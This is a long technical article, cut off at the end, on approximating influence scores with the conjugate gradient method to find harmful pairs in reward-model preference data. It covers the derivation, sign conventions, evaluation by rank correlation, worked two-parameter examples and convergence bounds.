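# Conjugate-gradient influence functions for large neural networks, and what the approximation costs in accuracy

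## Influence scores, reward models and three meanings of accuracy

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates, without retraining, how a trained model would change if one example were removed from its training data. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers use it there to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data and to look for harmful examples. The formula contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every trained parameter. For a large network that matrix is too big to store, so practitioners solve a linear system instead, often with an iterative solver called the conjugate gradient method, and accept an approximate answer.

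Whether an approximate answer is good enough depends on the use. One use is cleaning preference data, which consists of pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, one prompt asks who to call if you are locked out of your car. One answer suggests the emergency roadside assistance number for that make of car. The other recommends an app as the fastest way to get a jump-start. The labeller chose the second answer, even though a jump-start does not open a locked door. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to rank 15,000 pairs by how harmful they were, and found this pair among the worst 100.

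The label looks wrong, but a curator has to decide whether deleting this pair would improve the resulting model. A wrong label may do no measurable harm if thousands of other pairs outweigh it, and harm may also come from labels that are defensible.

### What a reward model learns from a pair

The model here is a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers use it in place of human judges. A language model generates answers, the reward model rates each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher ratings. Mistakes in the reward model therefore carry over to the language model. For example, if labellers favoured flattering answers, the reward model learns to rate such answers highly, and training on those ratings makes the language model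 more flattering.

Training usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a description of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

Let d be the chosen answer's reward minus the other answer's. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when d = 0, falls to 0.13 when d = 2, and rises to 2.13 when d = −2. The size of the pair's gradient with respect to the parameters is proportional to σ(−d), which is 0.12 at d = 2 and 0.88 at d = −2. So if the reward model already scores the better answer higher by 2, a flipped label produces a gradient about seven times as large as the correct label would, and in the opposite direction. This is one reason to expect that influence scores can find bad labels.

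Few people who tune a large model for this purpose train all of its weights. Many use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small trained addition to the original weights, which stay fixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) uses one in a reward model and writes it as W′ = W + BA, where W is an original d × d weight matrix, B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B, which together hold 32,768 numbers when d = 2,048 and r = 8, compared with 4.2 million in W. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained their reward model this way, on top of a language model with about a billion parameters. They reported about 1.2 million adapter weights and computed influence over those weights only.

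### Deriving the score

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training pair z when the trained parameters have the value θ, and let R(θ) be the average of that loss over all n training pairs. Suppose that training finds the minimum of R. Now give one pair z a little extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At ε = 0, this is the model as trained. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels the pair's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting the pair.

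At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate both sides with respect to ε. The first term gives H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The second term gives ∇L(z, θ) plus a piece that carries a factor ε and disappears at ε = 0. What remains is H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore

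dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

This is the direction in which the parameters move as the pair gains weight. Nobody cares much about the parameters themselves, so the last step brings in the loss V on a validation set of trusted pairs. By the chain rule,

influence score of z = dV/dε = −∇Vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The score is minus the validation gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Deleting a training example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is the score times −1/n. With 8,500 training pairs, a score of 0.85 predicts that deleting the pair lowers the validation loss by 0.0001. Single examples typically have tiny effects, which matters when trying to measure them.

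The two gradients show whether the training pair and the validation set pull the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian weights that comparison by how freely the parameters can move. For example, a model might have two parameters that don't interact, with curvature 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If the validation gradient is (1, 1) and the training gradient is (1, −0.2), the score without curvature is −(1 − 0.2) = −0.8. With curvature, the sign flips and the score is −(1/10 − 0.2/0.1) = +1.9. The training pair pulls only weakly on the second parameter, but the rest of the data hardly holds that parameter in place, so the weak pull moves it a long way. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian term as the "resistance" of the other training points. They also show its effect on a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with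 the same label as the test image came out as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. With it, many images that shared the test image's label came out as harmful.

An influence score depends on the validation set used to compute it. Min and colleagues were looking for labellers who favour length, so they flagged the locked-car pair using a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one. In this case, "harmful" means increasing the loss on those pairs.

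The derivation used three assumptions. First, the parameters sit at a minimum of the training loss; otherwise the gradient in the optimality condition is not zero. Second, the Hessian is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction. This guarantees that the inverse exists and that the minimum is locally unique. Third, the change in weight is small enough for a first derivative to describe it. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, a condition that regularised logistic regression meets but neural networks usually do not. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list the usual violations of these assumptions: the loss surface often has flat or downward-curving directions, and developers rarely train until the loss stops falling.

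### Which sign means harmful

With the minus sign in the formula, a positive score marks a harmful example. Giving that example more weight raises the validation loss, and deleting it should lower the loss. Koh and Liang, Min and colleagues, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias all define the score this way, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias delete the pairs with the most positive scores.

Many papers omit the minus sign, including *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), *LoRIF* (2026) and the paper by Sindlinger and colleagues. Sindlinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, whereas the version without the minus sign gives the effect of removing the example. Both conventions are correct, but a curator who uses scores without the minus sign and deletes the highest tenth will discard the most useful data. The terminology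 is also confusing. Min and colleagues use "negatively-contributing" for examples with *positive* scores, and their appendix labels the helpful examples as the top four by influence in one figure and as the bottom four in the next.

### Why nobody inverts the Hessian

An adapter of 1.2 million weights is small for a language model, but its Hessian has 1.2 million rows and columns. That is about 1.4 trillion entries, or nearly 6 terabytes at four bytes each. Min and colleagues trained an adapter of 42 million weights on an 8-billion-parameter model. That adapter's Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries and take up 7 petabytes. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, for n examples and p parameters.

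Computing the score requires only the vector H⁻¹∇V, not the Hessian itself, and an iterative solver can find that vector from the products of H with other vectors. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) expresses this requirement as a linear operator, a procedure that takes a vector v and returns Hv. The procedure takes little compute. It first computes the gradient of the loss, ∇R, and keeps a record of the computation. It then takes the dot product ∇R · v, which is a single number, and differentiates it, treating v as constant. The derivative is Hv.

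For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, with loss a²b, and let v = (1, 3). The gradient is (2ab, a²), and its dot product with v is 2ab + 3a². Differentiating that gives (2b + 6a, 2a), which equals the Hessian times v, but the calculation never forms a matrix. For the 1.2-million-weight adapter, the largest object is a vector of 1.2 million numbers, about 5 megabytes. For one training example, the product takes roughly as long to compute as the gradient, so a product over the full training set takes about as long as a pass through the data.

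Koh and Liang point to a second saving. The vector H⁻¹∇V does not depend on the training pair, so one solve per validation target is enough. The score of each training pair is then minus the dot product of that vector with the pair's gradient.

### Three standards for an approximate score

When someone calls a score computed in this way accurate, the claim can mean at least three different things.

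The least demanding standard is the *converged score*. Practitioners usually add a small positive number to the Hessian's diagonal before solving (damping) and stop the solver after a limited number of steps. The converged score is what conjugate gradient would give if it ran until the answer settled, using the damped Hessian over the full training set. Checking a solution against this standard requires no retraining, only multiplying the solver's vector by that damped Hessian and measuring how close the result is to the validation gradient. A solution can still miss the standard if, as in Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, each Hessian-vector product is estimated from 20 training pairs instead of all of them.

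Accuracy can also mean closeness to *exact influence*, the value of the formula with the true, undamped Hessian and no solver error. A solver can converge perfectly and still be far from this value because of damping. With damping of 0.01, for example, a direction of curvature 0.001 contributes one eleventh of its exact share. Exact influence may also not be well defined for neural networks. Hong and colleagues computed the whole Hessian for small networks trained on 8-by-8-pixel images and found that it was typically singular or nearly so, which means that it has no inverse or a very unstable one. So instead of using the true inverse as a reference, they applied each approximate inverse to a vector, multiplied the result by the Hessian, and measured the distance from the original vector.

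The *retraining effect* is the change measured after deleting the data and training again, and it is the standard that matters for the locked-car pair. Even exact influence can mispredict it, as an example without a neural network shows. Suppose the "model" is the average of n numbers, fitted by squared error. The Hessian is exactly 1, the minimum is exact, and the only assumption that fails is that the deletion is infinitesimal. When one number out of thousands is deleted, the influence formula predicts the shift in the average almost perfectly. When a tenth of the numbers are deleted, it gives 90% of the true shift, and when half are deleted, it gives 50%, because it divides by the old number of data points while the true average divides by the new one. Filtering a preference dataset means deleting hundreds or thousands of pairs at once, which is well outside the regime of the derivation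 even when influence is computed exactly.

The retraining effect is also somewhat hard to define and measure for real networks. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect of leaving out a single example is highly sensitive to this randomness. The starting point for retraining also varies. For a convolutional network, Koh and Liang deleted a point and continued training from the already trained parameters, while Fein and Aranguiz-Dias went back to the original checkpoint. The predicted and reported quantities can also differ. The score predicts validation *loss*, but Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report *accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Loss can fall without changing which answer ranks higher in any pair, so accuracy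 can stay the same.

Influence scores can fail one of these standards and still meet the next. They can be wrong in size and still rank the training pairs in nearly the right order, which may be enough for deciding what to delete first.

### Measuring agreement by rank

This is why most tests of influence scores use a rank correlation. Spearman's version replaces each value with its position in sorted order and then computes an ordinary correlation between the positions. The result is 1 for identical order, −1 for reversed order and around 0 for no relation. Suppose that four deletions change the validation loss by −0.004, −0.001, 0.002 and 0.010, and that a method predicted −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The rank correlation is 1, even though every prediction is a hundred times too large. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) states that any strictly increasing transformation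 of the predictions leaves the rank correlation unchanged, so it cannot show whether predicted changes have the correct magnitude. In the example of the average, a method that misses half of the true shift would still rank deletions of equal size correctly.

The standard test built on this is the linear data-modelling score, or LDS, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced as a test of counterfactual predictions. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train several models on each, using different random seeds. For each subset, they average the measured loss on a chosen query example across the seeds. The predicted value for a subset is the sum of its examples' influence scores. Positive scores mark harmful examples, so a higher sum predicts a higher loss. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and measurements across subsets, usually averaged over many queries.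 The procedure requires a lot of compute. Hong and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and 50 seeds per subset, so they trained 5,000 models for every setting. This was feasible because their training set had only 1,617 tiny images.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes out too low when models are retrained with only a few seeds per subset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness in retraining pulls the measured correlation towards zero, by a factor that depends on the noise and the number of seeds. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, they estimate that retraining noise causes 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset, at the median query. By their formula for ordinary correlation, a method with perfect predictions would then score about 0.48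 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. On QNLI, a language task where the ratio is only 0.19, such a method would score 0.92 with a single seed. An LDS of 0.4 can therefore reflect quite different accuracy in two papers, and it makes little sense to compare the scores without knowing the number of seeds.

The LDS is also an imperfect test of whether scores will help a curator prune data. It uses random subsets, often half the data, so each prediction sums over many examples and errors in individual scores can average out. Pruning selects examples from one extreme of the ranking, and some may be there because their scores have large errors. Even a good ranking doesn't show how many examples to delete. That depends on where the true effect of deletion changes from helpful to harmful, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the position of zero or the scale of the scores. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias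 addressed this by deleting different percentages of the data and retraining the reward model at each one.

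## How conjugate gradient computes an influence score

Conjugate gradient builds H⁻¹∇V from a series of Hessian-vector products. Shewchuk (1994), in *An Introduction to the Conjugate Gradient Method Without the Agonizing Pain*, calls it the most prominent iterative method for sparse systems of linear equations, those whose matrix is mostly zeros. A neural network's Hessian isn't sparse, but conjugate gradient requires only its products with vectors.

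### Turning the inverse into a minimisation

Write g for the validation gradient ∇V, and A for the damped Hessian H + λI, where λ is the damping. The product Av is just Hv + λv, so damping adds almost no work. The solver looks for the vector x that satisfies Ax = g. Define the quadratic function

φ(x) = ½ xᵀAx − gᵀx.

The gradient of φ is Ax − g, which is zero exactly when Ax = g. If A is positive definite, φ is shaped like a bowl, and its single lowest point is A⁻¹g. For example, with one parameter, A = 4 and g = 2, the function is 2x² − 2x. Its lowest point is at x = 0.5, the same answer as dividing 2 by 4.

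Koh and Liang introduce the method in this way, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives the version with damping. Damping matters because φ has a unique minimum only if A is positive definite, meaning that φ curves upwards in every direction. If φ curves downwards in any direction, it falls without limit and has no minimum to find. Koh and Liang met this problem with a convolutional network whose training had not converged. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. The damping has to exceed the Hessian's strongest downward curvature, which a practitioner usually doesn't know in advance. If the Gauss-Newton matrix is used instead of the Hessian, any positive damping is enough when the loss is convex in the model's outputs, because the matrix then has no downward curvature.

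### The algorithm line by line

The solver keeps three vectors, each with one entry per trained parameter: the current estimate x, the residual r = g − Ax, and a search direction d. It normally starts from x = 0, which makes the residual equal to g, and it takes g as the first direction too. Then it repeats these lines:

1. Multiply: q = Ad.
2. Step length: α = (r·r) / (d·q).
3. Update: x ← x + αd.
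4. New residual: r′ = r − αq.
5. Stop if r′ is small enough, or if the limit on steps has been reached.
6. New direction: β = (r′·r′) / (r·r), then d ← r′ + βd and r ← r′.

Only line 1 uses the training data. The other lines are additions and dot products, which take negligible time for a vector of a million numbers.

The residual is the amount by which the current estimate fails to solve the system. It is also the negative gradient of φ, so it points in the direction of steepest descent. Along the direction d, φ is a parabola, and line 2 computes the step to its lowest point by dividing the downward slope by the curvature. The step is therefore long when the curvature is small. Line 4 follows from the definition of the residual, because g − A(x + αd) = r − αAd. Line 1 already computed Ad, so line 4 doesn't need a second product.

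The usual stopping test in line 5 ends the run when the length of the residual divided by the length of g falls below a chosen tolerance. Practitioners may also cap the number of steps and accept the solver's estimate at that point.

### Why the directions have to be conjugate

Line 6 distinguishes conjugate gradient from steepest descent, which would take r′ as its next direction. Each step of steepest descent partly undoes the previous ones, because moving along a new direction generally takes the estimate away from the minimum of φ along the earlier directions.

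Two directions d and d′ are conjugate if dᵀAd′ = 0. This is like being perpendicular, except that the curvature matrix enters the dot product. Suppose that x already minimises φ along d, which means that d·(Ax − g) = 0. After a move of any length α along d′, the slope along d is

d·(A(x + αd′) − g) = d·(Ax − g) + α dᵀAd′ = 0 + 0.

The estimate is still at the minimum along d, so the solver never has to return to that direction.

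The formula for β makes the new direction conjugate to the last one. From line 4, Ad = (r − r′)/α. Successive residuals are perpendicular, so r′·Ad = −(r′·r′)/α, while line 2 gives d·Ad = (r·r)/α. The new direction r′ + βd is conjugate to d when r′·Ad + β d·Ad = 0, and solving for β gives the ratio in line 6. Older directions need no correction, because the product of A with each of them is a multiple of the difference between two earlier residuals, and r′ is perpendicular to both. The solver can therefore store only four vectors, which take about 20 megabytes for an adapter of 1.2 million weights.

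These properties also guarantee that the method finishes. Each new residual is perpendicular to all earlier ones, and a p-dimensional space can contain at most p non-zero vectors that are all perpendicular to each other. For a model with p parameters, the residual therefore reaches zero after at most p steps, and x is then exactly A⁻¹g.

The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but on a real computer rounding errors gradually destroy conjugacy. Even in exact arithmetic, it would be of little use for a large model, because with 1.2 million adapter weights the limit is 1.2 million steps. If each step required a ten-minute pass through the training data, 1.2 million steps would take about 23 years, while 50 steps would take a little over eight hours. People who use the method on large models therefore stop it early and rely on the estimate being good by then, which depends on the spread of the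 Hessian's curvatures.

### A worked example with two parameters

Stopping early can change which training example a curator deletes, even in a tiny system. Let

A = [[4, 1], [1, 3]] and g = (1, 2).

The solver starts with x = (0, 0) and r = d = (1, 2). The product Ad is (6, 7). The step length is (1 + 4) / (1·6 + 2·7) = 5/20 = 0.25, so the first estimate is x = (0.25, 0.5). The new residual is (1, 2) − 0.25·(6, 7) = (−0.5, 0.25), a quarter as long as g.

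For the next direction, β = 0.3125/5 = 0.0625, which gives d = (−0.5, 0.25) + 0.0625·(1, 2) = (−0.4375, 0.375). This direction is conjugate to the previous one because its dot product with (6, 7) is −2.625 + 2.625 = 0. The second product is Ad = (−1.375, 0.6875), the step length is 0.3125/0.859375 ≈ 0.364, and the new estimate is x ≈ (0.0909, 0.6364), or exactly (1/11, 7/11). The residual is now zero, so the method has solved this two-parameter problem in two steps.

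After the same first step, steepest descent would have moved along (−0.5, 0.25) and reached (0.083, 0.583). The residual there is g/12, so the same zigzag repeats at one twelfth the scale, and the method keeps approaching the answer without ever reaching it.

Training example a has gradient (−2, −0.2), and training example b has gradient (0, −1). The score of each is minus the dot product of its gradient with x.

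| Vector used | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| g itself, (1, 2) | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| After one step, (0.25, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After two steps, exact, (0.0909, 0.6364) | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Both scores are positive, so both examples are harmful. A curator who can delete only one would choose example a after one step and example b after two. The choice changes because the one-step estimate overstates how far the first parameter can move. Example a acts almost entirely on that parameter, which has the higher curvature and interacts with the second. Example b acts only on the second parameter, where the exact vector has most of its weight.

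The ranking is still wrong after the first step, but this can't be seen from the residual or φ. The residual has shrunk by three quarters, and φ has fallen from 0 to −0.625, which is 92% of the way to its minimum of −0.682.

### One step gives gradient similarity

The first two rows of the table rank a and b in the same order, and the same thing happens for any matrix and any number of training examples. From a zero start, the first direction is g, so the first estimate is αg with α = (g·g) / (g·Ag). The score of a training example z after one step is therefore

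−α g·∇L(z, θ).

This is α times the gradient similarity, the score that results from replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. The step length α depends on the validation gradient and the Hessian but not on z, so it scales every training example's score equally and can't change their order. Computing Ag takes a full pass over the training set, and after that pass α is the only information about curvature in the score.

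Stopping after one step therefore ranks the training data for a given validation point exactly as gradient similarity does. On Koh and Liang's handwritten 1s and 7s, for instance, a one-step solve would repeat the errors they found when they left out the inverse Hessian. Changing the damping doesn't affect the ranking, because it only alters α.

The result depends on α being positive, which holds whenever g·Ag is positive. With too little damping on a network's Hessian, g·Ag can be negative. The first step then goes backwards and every score has the wrong sign, so a curator would delete the examples that gradient similarity ranks as most useful. A solver can detect this by checking the sign of d·q in line 2, since a negative value at any step means the curvature in that direction is negative.

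The second estimate is a combination of g and Ag, the third adds A²g, and so on. At each step, the possible combinations form a Krylov subspace, and conjugate gradient finds the point in it where φ is lowest. For an adapter with 1.2 million weights, 50 steps confine the answer to a subspace of 50 dimensions. That can be enough if the validation gradient lies mostly along a few curvature directions, but a small number of steps leaves the scores tied to gradient similarity. A useful check on a short run is to compare its ranking with the one from gradient similarity, which requires no solve. If the two rankings nearly match, the Hessian has contributed little. Curvature may hardly matter for those data, or the solver may have stopped too soon, and running more steps would show which.

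### From Hessian-free optimisation to influence functions

Conjugate gradient came to neural networks as a training method. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, Martens (2010) used it to adapt Newton's method, which approximates the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. The step p solves (H + λI)p = −∇f, where f is the training loss and H is its Hessian. Forming H was impractical, so he ran conjugate gradient on the quadratic using only Hessian-vector products. Numerical analysts had studied this approach for decades as truncated Newton, but according to Martens nobody had seriously applied it in machine learning.

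A simple way to approximate Hv is to compute the gradient at the current parameters and again a tiny distance away along v, subtract, and divide by the distance. Martens notes that this approach has numerical problems. He instead used an exact procedure that Pearlmutter published in 1994, extended to the Gauss-Newton matrix. On every problem he tried, the Gauss-Newton matrix gave better search directions than the Hessian, and multiplying a vector by it took about half the memory and nearly half the time.

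Martens tested the method on autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The established approach trained the layers one at a time before tuning the whole network. On a dataset of synthetic curves, Hessian-free training from random weights reached a test error of 0.20, compared with 0.82 for the established approach. On handwritten digits, its training error was lower (1.64 against 2.31), but its test error was about the same (2.78 against 2.72). These results show that conjugate gradient can extract useful curvature information from a deep network in far fewer than p steps. *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization* (2017) lists later work on the approach by Martens and Sutskever in 2011 and by Byrd and colleagues in 2011 and 2012.

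Koh and Liang adopted conjugate gradient in 2017, citing Martens for the observation that it gets close to the solution in fewer than p iterations. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias give the same history but write that Martens used conjugate gradient to approximate the Hessian. Martens, however, says that the products use the curvature matrix without approximation and that the error comes from stopping the solver early.

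Martens solved the system with the training gradient on the right-hand side. That gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, so the solution there would be zero too. Koh and Liang used the validation gradient instead. The rest of the algebra is the same, but errors in the solution have different consequences. In training, stopping the solve early gives an imperfect step, which the next step can correct because it starts from a fresh gradient. Martens describes later runs correcting directions that an earlier run had followed too far. An influence calculation solves the system once and ranks the data by the result, so no later step corrects the error. His success with truncated solves is therefore weaker evidence that they work for influence scores than it might seem.

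Martens's advice on when to stop needs similar care. He argues that the length of the residual is a bad criterion, because it fluctuates wildly during a run and shrinks towards zero only near the end, while φ falls at every step. He stopped when φ was no longer improving much. For runs of up to 100 steps, his rule was to stop once the last ten steps had contributed less than 0.5% of the total reduction in φ. Rules that stopped much earlier sped up the start of training but consistently gave worse results in the long run. He suggests this may be because short runs explore fewer directions of low curvature. The inverse Hessian gives those directions the most weight.

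The rule suits training, where the solve is meant to reduce φ. Data pruning needs a correct ranking, and in the two-parameter example the ranking was still wrong when φ had fallen 92% of the way to its minimum. A more direct check would store the gradients of a few hundred training pairs, score the pairs every few steps, and continue until their order stops changing. The extra dot products would take almost no time compared with the next pass through the data.

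Martens made two other changes that affect the link with gradient similarity. He started each run from the previous run's solution, because the systems in successive training steps are similar, and he reports that this improved performance by an order of magnitude. He also used a preconditioner, an easily inverted matrix M that roughly approximates A and makes the system easier to solve. His M was diagonal and built from squared gradients. With either change, the first estimate in an influence computation is no longer a multiple of g. Starting from an earlier solution adds that solution to the estimate. Preconditioning makes the estimate a multiple of M⁻¹g, so with a diagonal M the score is gradient similarity with a separate weight for each parameter.

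Bae and colleagues confusingly write in their main text that Koh and Liang used "non-linear" conjugate gradient. That term usually refers to a related algorithm that works on the loss itself, whose curvature changes as the parameters move. The quadratic in Bae and colleagues' appendix has fixed curvature, so the method for it is the linear one described here.

### What a solve costs

Each conjugate-gradient step passes over the whole training set once. With 8,500 training pairs and 50 steps, the solver computes 425,000 single-pair products, each taking about as long as computing a gradient. Scoring then requires 8,500 gradients, one per training pair, plus the dot products, so the solve accounts for about 98% of the computation.

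If the reward model trained for a single pass over the data, retraining it once would take less compute than the solve for one target. The solve is still worthwhile because the resulting vector scores every training pair. Measuring the same effects by leaving out one pair at a time would take 8,500 training runs.

The saving depends on which gradient the solver uses. The score ∇VᵀH⁻¹∇L contains two gradients, and since H is symmetric, the solver could use either. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) use the training example's gradient in the quadratic because they study how one example changes the parameters. Ranking a dataset that way would need a solve for each of the 8,500 pairs. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note that there are typically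 few measurements of interest and many training examples, so researchers solve for the measurement's gradient.

The two orders agree only if the solver converges. In the two-parameter example, one step from each training gradient gives scores of 0.57 for a and 0.67 for b, instead of 0.60 and 0.50. The ranking happens to be right this time because each training example gets its own step length. An unconverged score therefore depends on which gradient the solver starts from, even though the formula treats the two gradients symmetrically.

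Grosse and colleagues call conjugate gradient "inherently a full-batch algorithm", which they say is why it is less common for neural networks than for other large systems. Computing each product from a different small batch would be faster, but the matrix would then change during the run and the search directions would no longer be conjugate. Koh and Liang could use full passes over the data because their models were small. Their classifier for ten handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters and their convolutional network had 2,616, so even the worst case was a few thousand steps. They still found a sampling method significantly faster.

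### One solve for a whole validation set

A curator usually wants a score for the mean loss over a validation set rather than for the loss on a single pair. That score is the mean of the scores for the individual pairs. Running a separate 50-step solve for each of Min and colleagues' 2,629 validation pairs would take more than 130,000 passes through the training data.

Linearity removes nearly all of that work. Let g₁, …, gₘ be the gradients of the m validation pairs and let ḡ be their mean. Multiplying by A⁻¹ and averaging can happen in either order:

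(A⁻¹g₁ + … + A⁻¹gₘ) / m = A⁻¹ḡ.

One converged solve on the mean gradient gives the same mean score as m separate converged solves, provided they all use the same damping. It does not give the individual scores, however. A curator still needs separate solves to find out whether a training pair improves the model's performance on most validation pairs but makes it much worse on a few.

The shortcut of solving once on the mean validation gradient is exact only at convergence, because the step lengths α depend on the right-hand side. With the matrix from before and validation gradients (1, 2) and (0, 1), the exact solutions are (1/11, 7/11) and (−1/11, 4/11). Their mean is (0, 0.5), and two steps on the mean gradient (0.5, 1.5) give the same vector. After one step, the separate solves give (0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0.333), with mean (0.125, 0.417), but the single solve gives (0.135, 0.405). Separate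 one-step solves use a different step length for each validation gradient, so their average can rank training pairs differently from gradient similarity with the mean gradient. The single one-step solve always gives the same ranking as that similarity.

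## Where the error comes from, according to theory

On a large reward model, the solver uses a damped matrix and stops long before it reaches the exact solution. The undamped matrix may have negative eigenvalues, and the solver may estimate each product with the matrix from a small sample of the data. All of these change the vector x and therefore the influence scores.

The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue, which equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. Multiplying the validation gradient by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. Flat directions therefore get the largest weights, and most of the errors below are largest there.

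### Stopping early

Write x* for the converged solution A⁻¹g and xₖ for the estimate after k steps from zero. The usual way to measure the error e = xₖ − x* is the curvature-weighted length ‖e‖ = √(eᵀAe). Half its square is the height of φ above its minimum. The classical guarantee, which *Prior-preconditioned conjugate gradient method for accelerated Gibbs sampling* (2018) describes as only a partial explanation of how the method behaves, is

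‖xₖ − x*‖ ≤ 2 · ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ · ‖x*‖.

Here κ is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of A divided by the smallest. Suppose the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 100, some directions are completely flat, and the damping is 0.01. Then κ is about 10,000, √κ is 100, and each step multiplies the bound by 99/101. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction of the error takes at least ln 200 / ln(101/99), or about 265, steps. At ten minutes per pass through the data, that is about 44 hours. After 50 steps, the bound only guarantees that the error is below 74% of its starting value. For the first 34 steps, the factor of 2 keeps the bound above the starting error, so it guarantees no reduction.

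The number of steps grows with the square root of κ, so damping strongly affects it. Damping of 1 would reduce it to 27 steps, and damping of 0.0001 would raise it to about 2,650. Real models can have eigenvalues above 100. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix at about 270 for a small image classifier, 1,600 for the language model Llama-1 7B and 5,600 for Mistral 7B. The Llama model would need about 1,060 steps with damping of 0.01, and 48 with damping of 5, the value in their recommended settings. An adapter has far fewer weights than these models, and its largest eigenvalue may be quite different.

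A hundredfold reduction sounds like plenty, but what it guarantees for a single score is weaker. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the score of training pair z is at most

0.01 · √(gᵀA⁻¹g) · √(g_zᵀA⁻¹g_z), where g_z is the pair's gradient.

The converged score is the product of the same two square roots and a number between −1 and 1, which measures how well the two gradients align after accounting for curvature. The guarantee therefore limits the error in that alignment to 0.01. A pair with an alignment of 0.3 will keep the correct sign, but a pair with an alignment of 0.005 could get the wrong one. Many pairs may have alignments that small in a space with a million dimensions, because two random directions there are nearly perpendicular. If so, scores at the top of the ranking are much more reliable than those in the middle.

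In practice, conjugate gradient often does better than the bound, which uses only the two extreme eigenvalues. After k steps the error equals p(A) times the starting error, where p is the polynomial of degree k with p(0) = 1 that makes the error smallest. If A has only three distinct eigenvalues, a cubic with a root at each one removes the error in three steps, however large κ is. If the eigenvalues form tight clusters, one root in a cluster nearly cancels the error for all the eigenvalues in it.

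Each large isolated eigenvalue adds about one step. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) gives a bound that excludes the ℓ largest eigenvalues, uses the condition number of the rest, and counts only k − ℓ steps. If ten of the eigenvalues in the example lie above 1 and the rest below, 10 + 27 = 37 steps are enough, instead of 265. Neural networks plausibly fit this pattern, since their Hessians typically have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Isolated small eigenvalues delay convergence longer than large ones do.

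Rounding errors cancel part of this gain. *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples* (2022) shows that large outlying eigenvalues make conjugate gradient more sensitive to these errors. On a computer, the method behaves like conjugate gradient in exact arithmetic on a larger problem, with a tight cluster of eigenvalues in place of each original one. The solver may therefore need several steps for the same outlier, which makes the estimate of 37 steps optimistic.

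A preconditioner M makes the speed of convergence depend on the eigenvalues of M⁻¹A instead of those of A. If M matched A's curvature to within a factor of 1.25 in every direction, those eigenvalues would lie between 0.8 and 1.25, and three steps would guarantee the hundredfold reduction. Such an M is hard to find for a network. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature as the preconditioner for a simpler solver. The preconditioned solver usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas the plain version can need thousands.

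Their analysis of the plain solver also shows where an early stop does its damage. That solver, a truncated Neumann series, takes steps of fixed size α down the quadratic φ. After J steps, its result is approximately

(G + (λ + 1/(αJ)) I)⁻¹ g,

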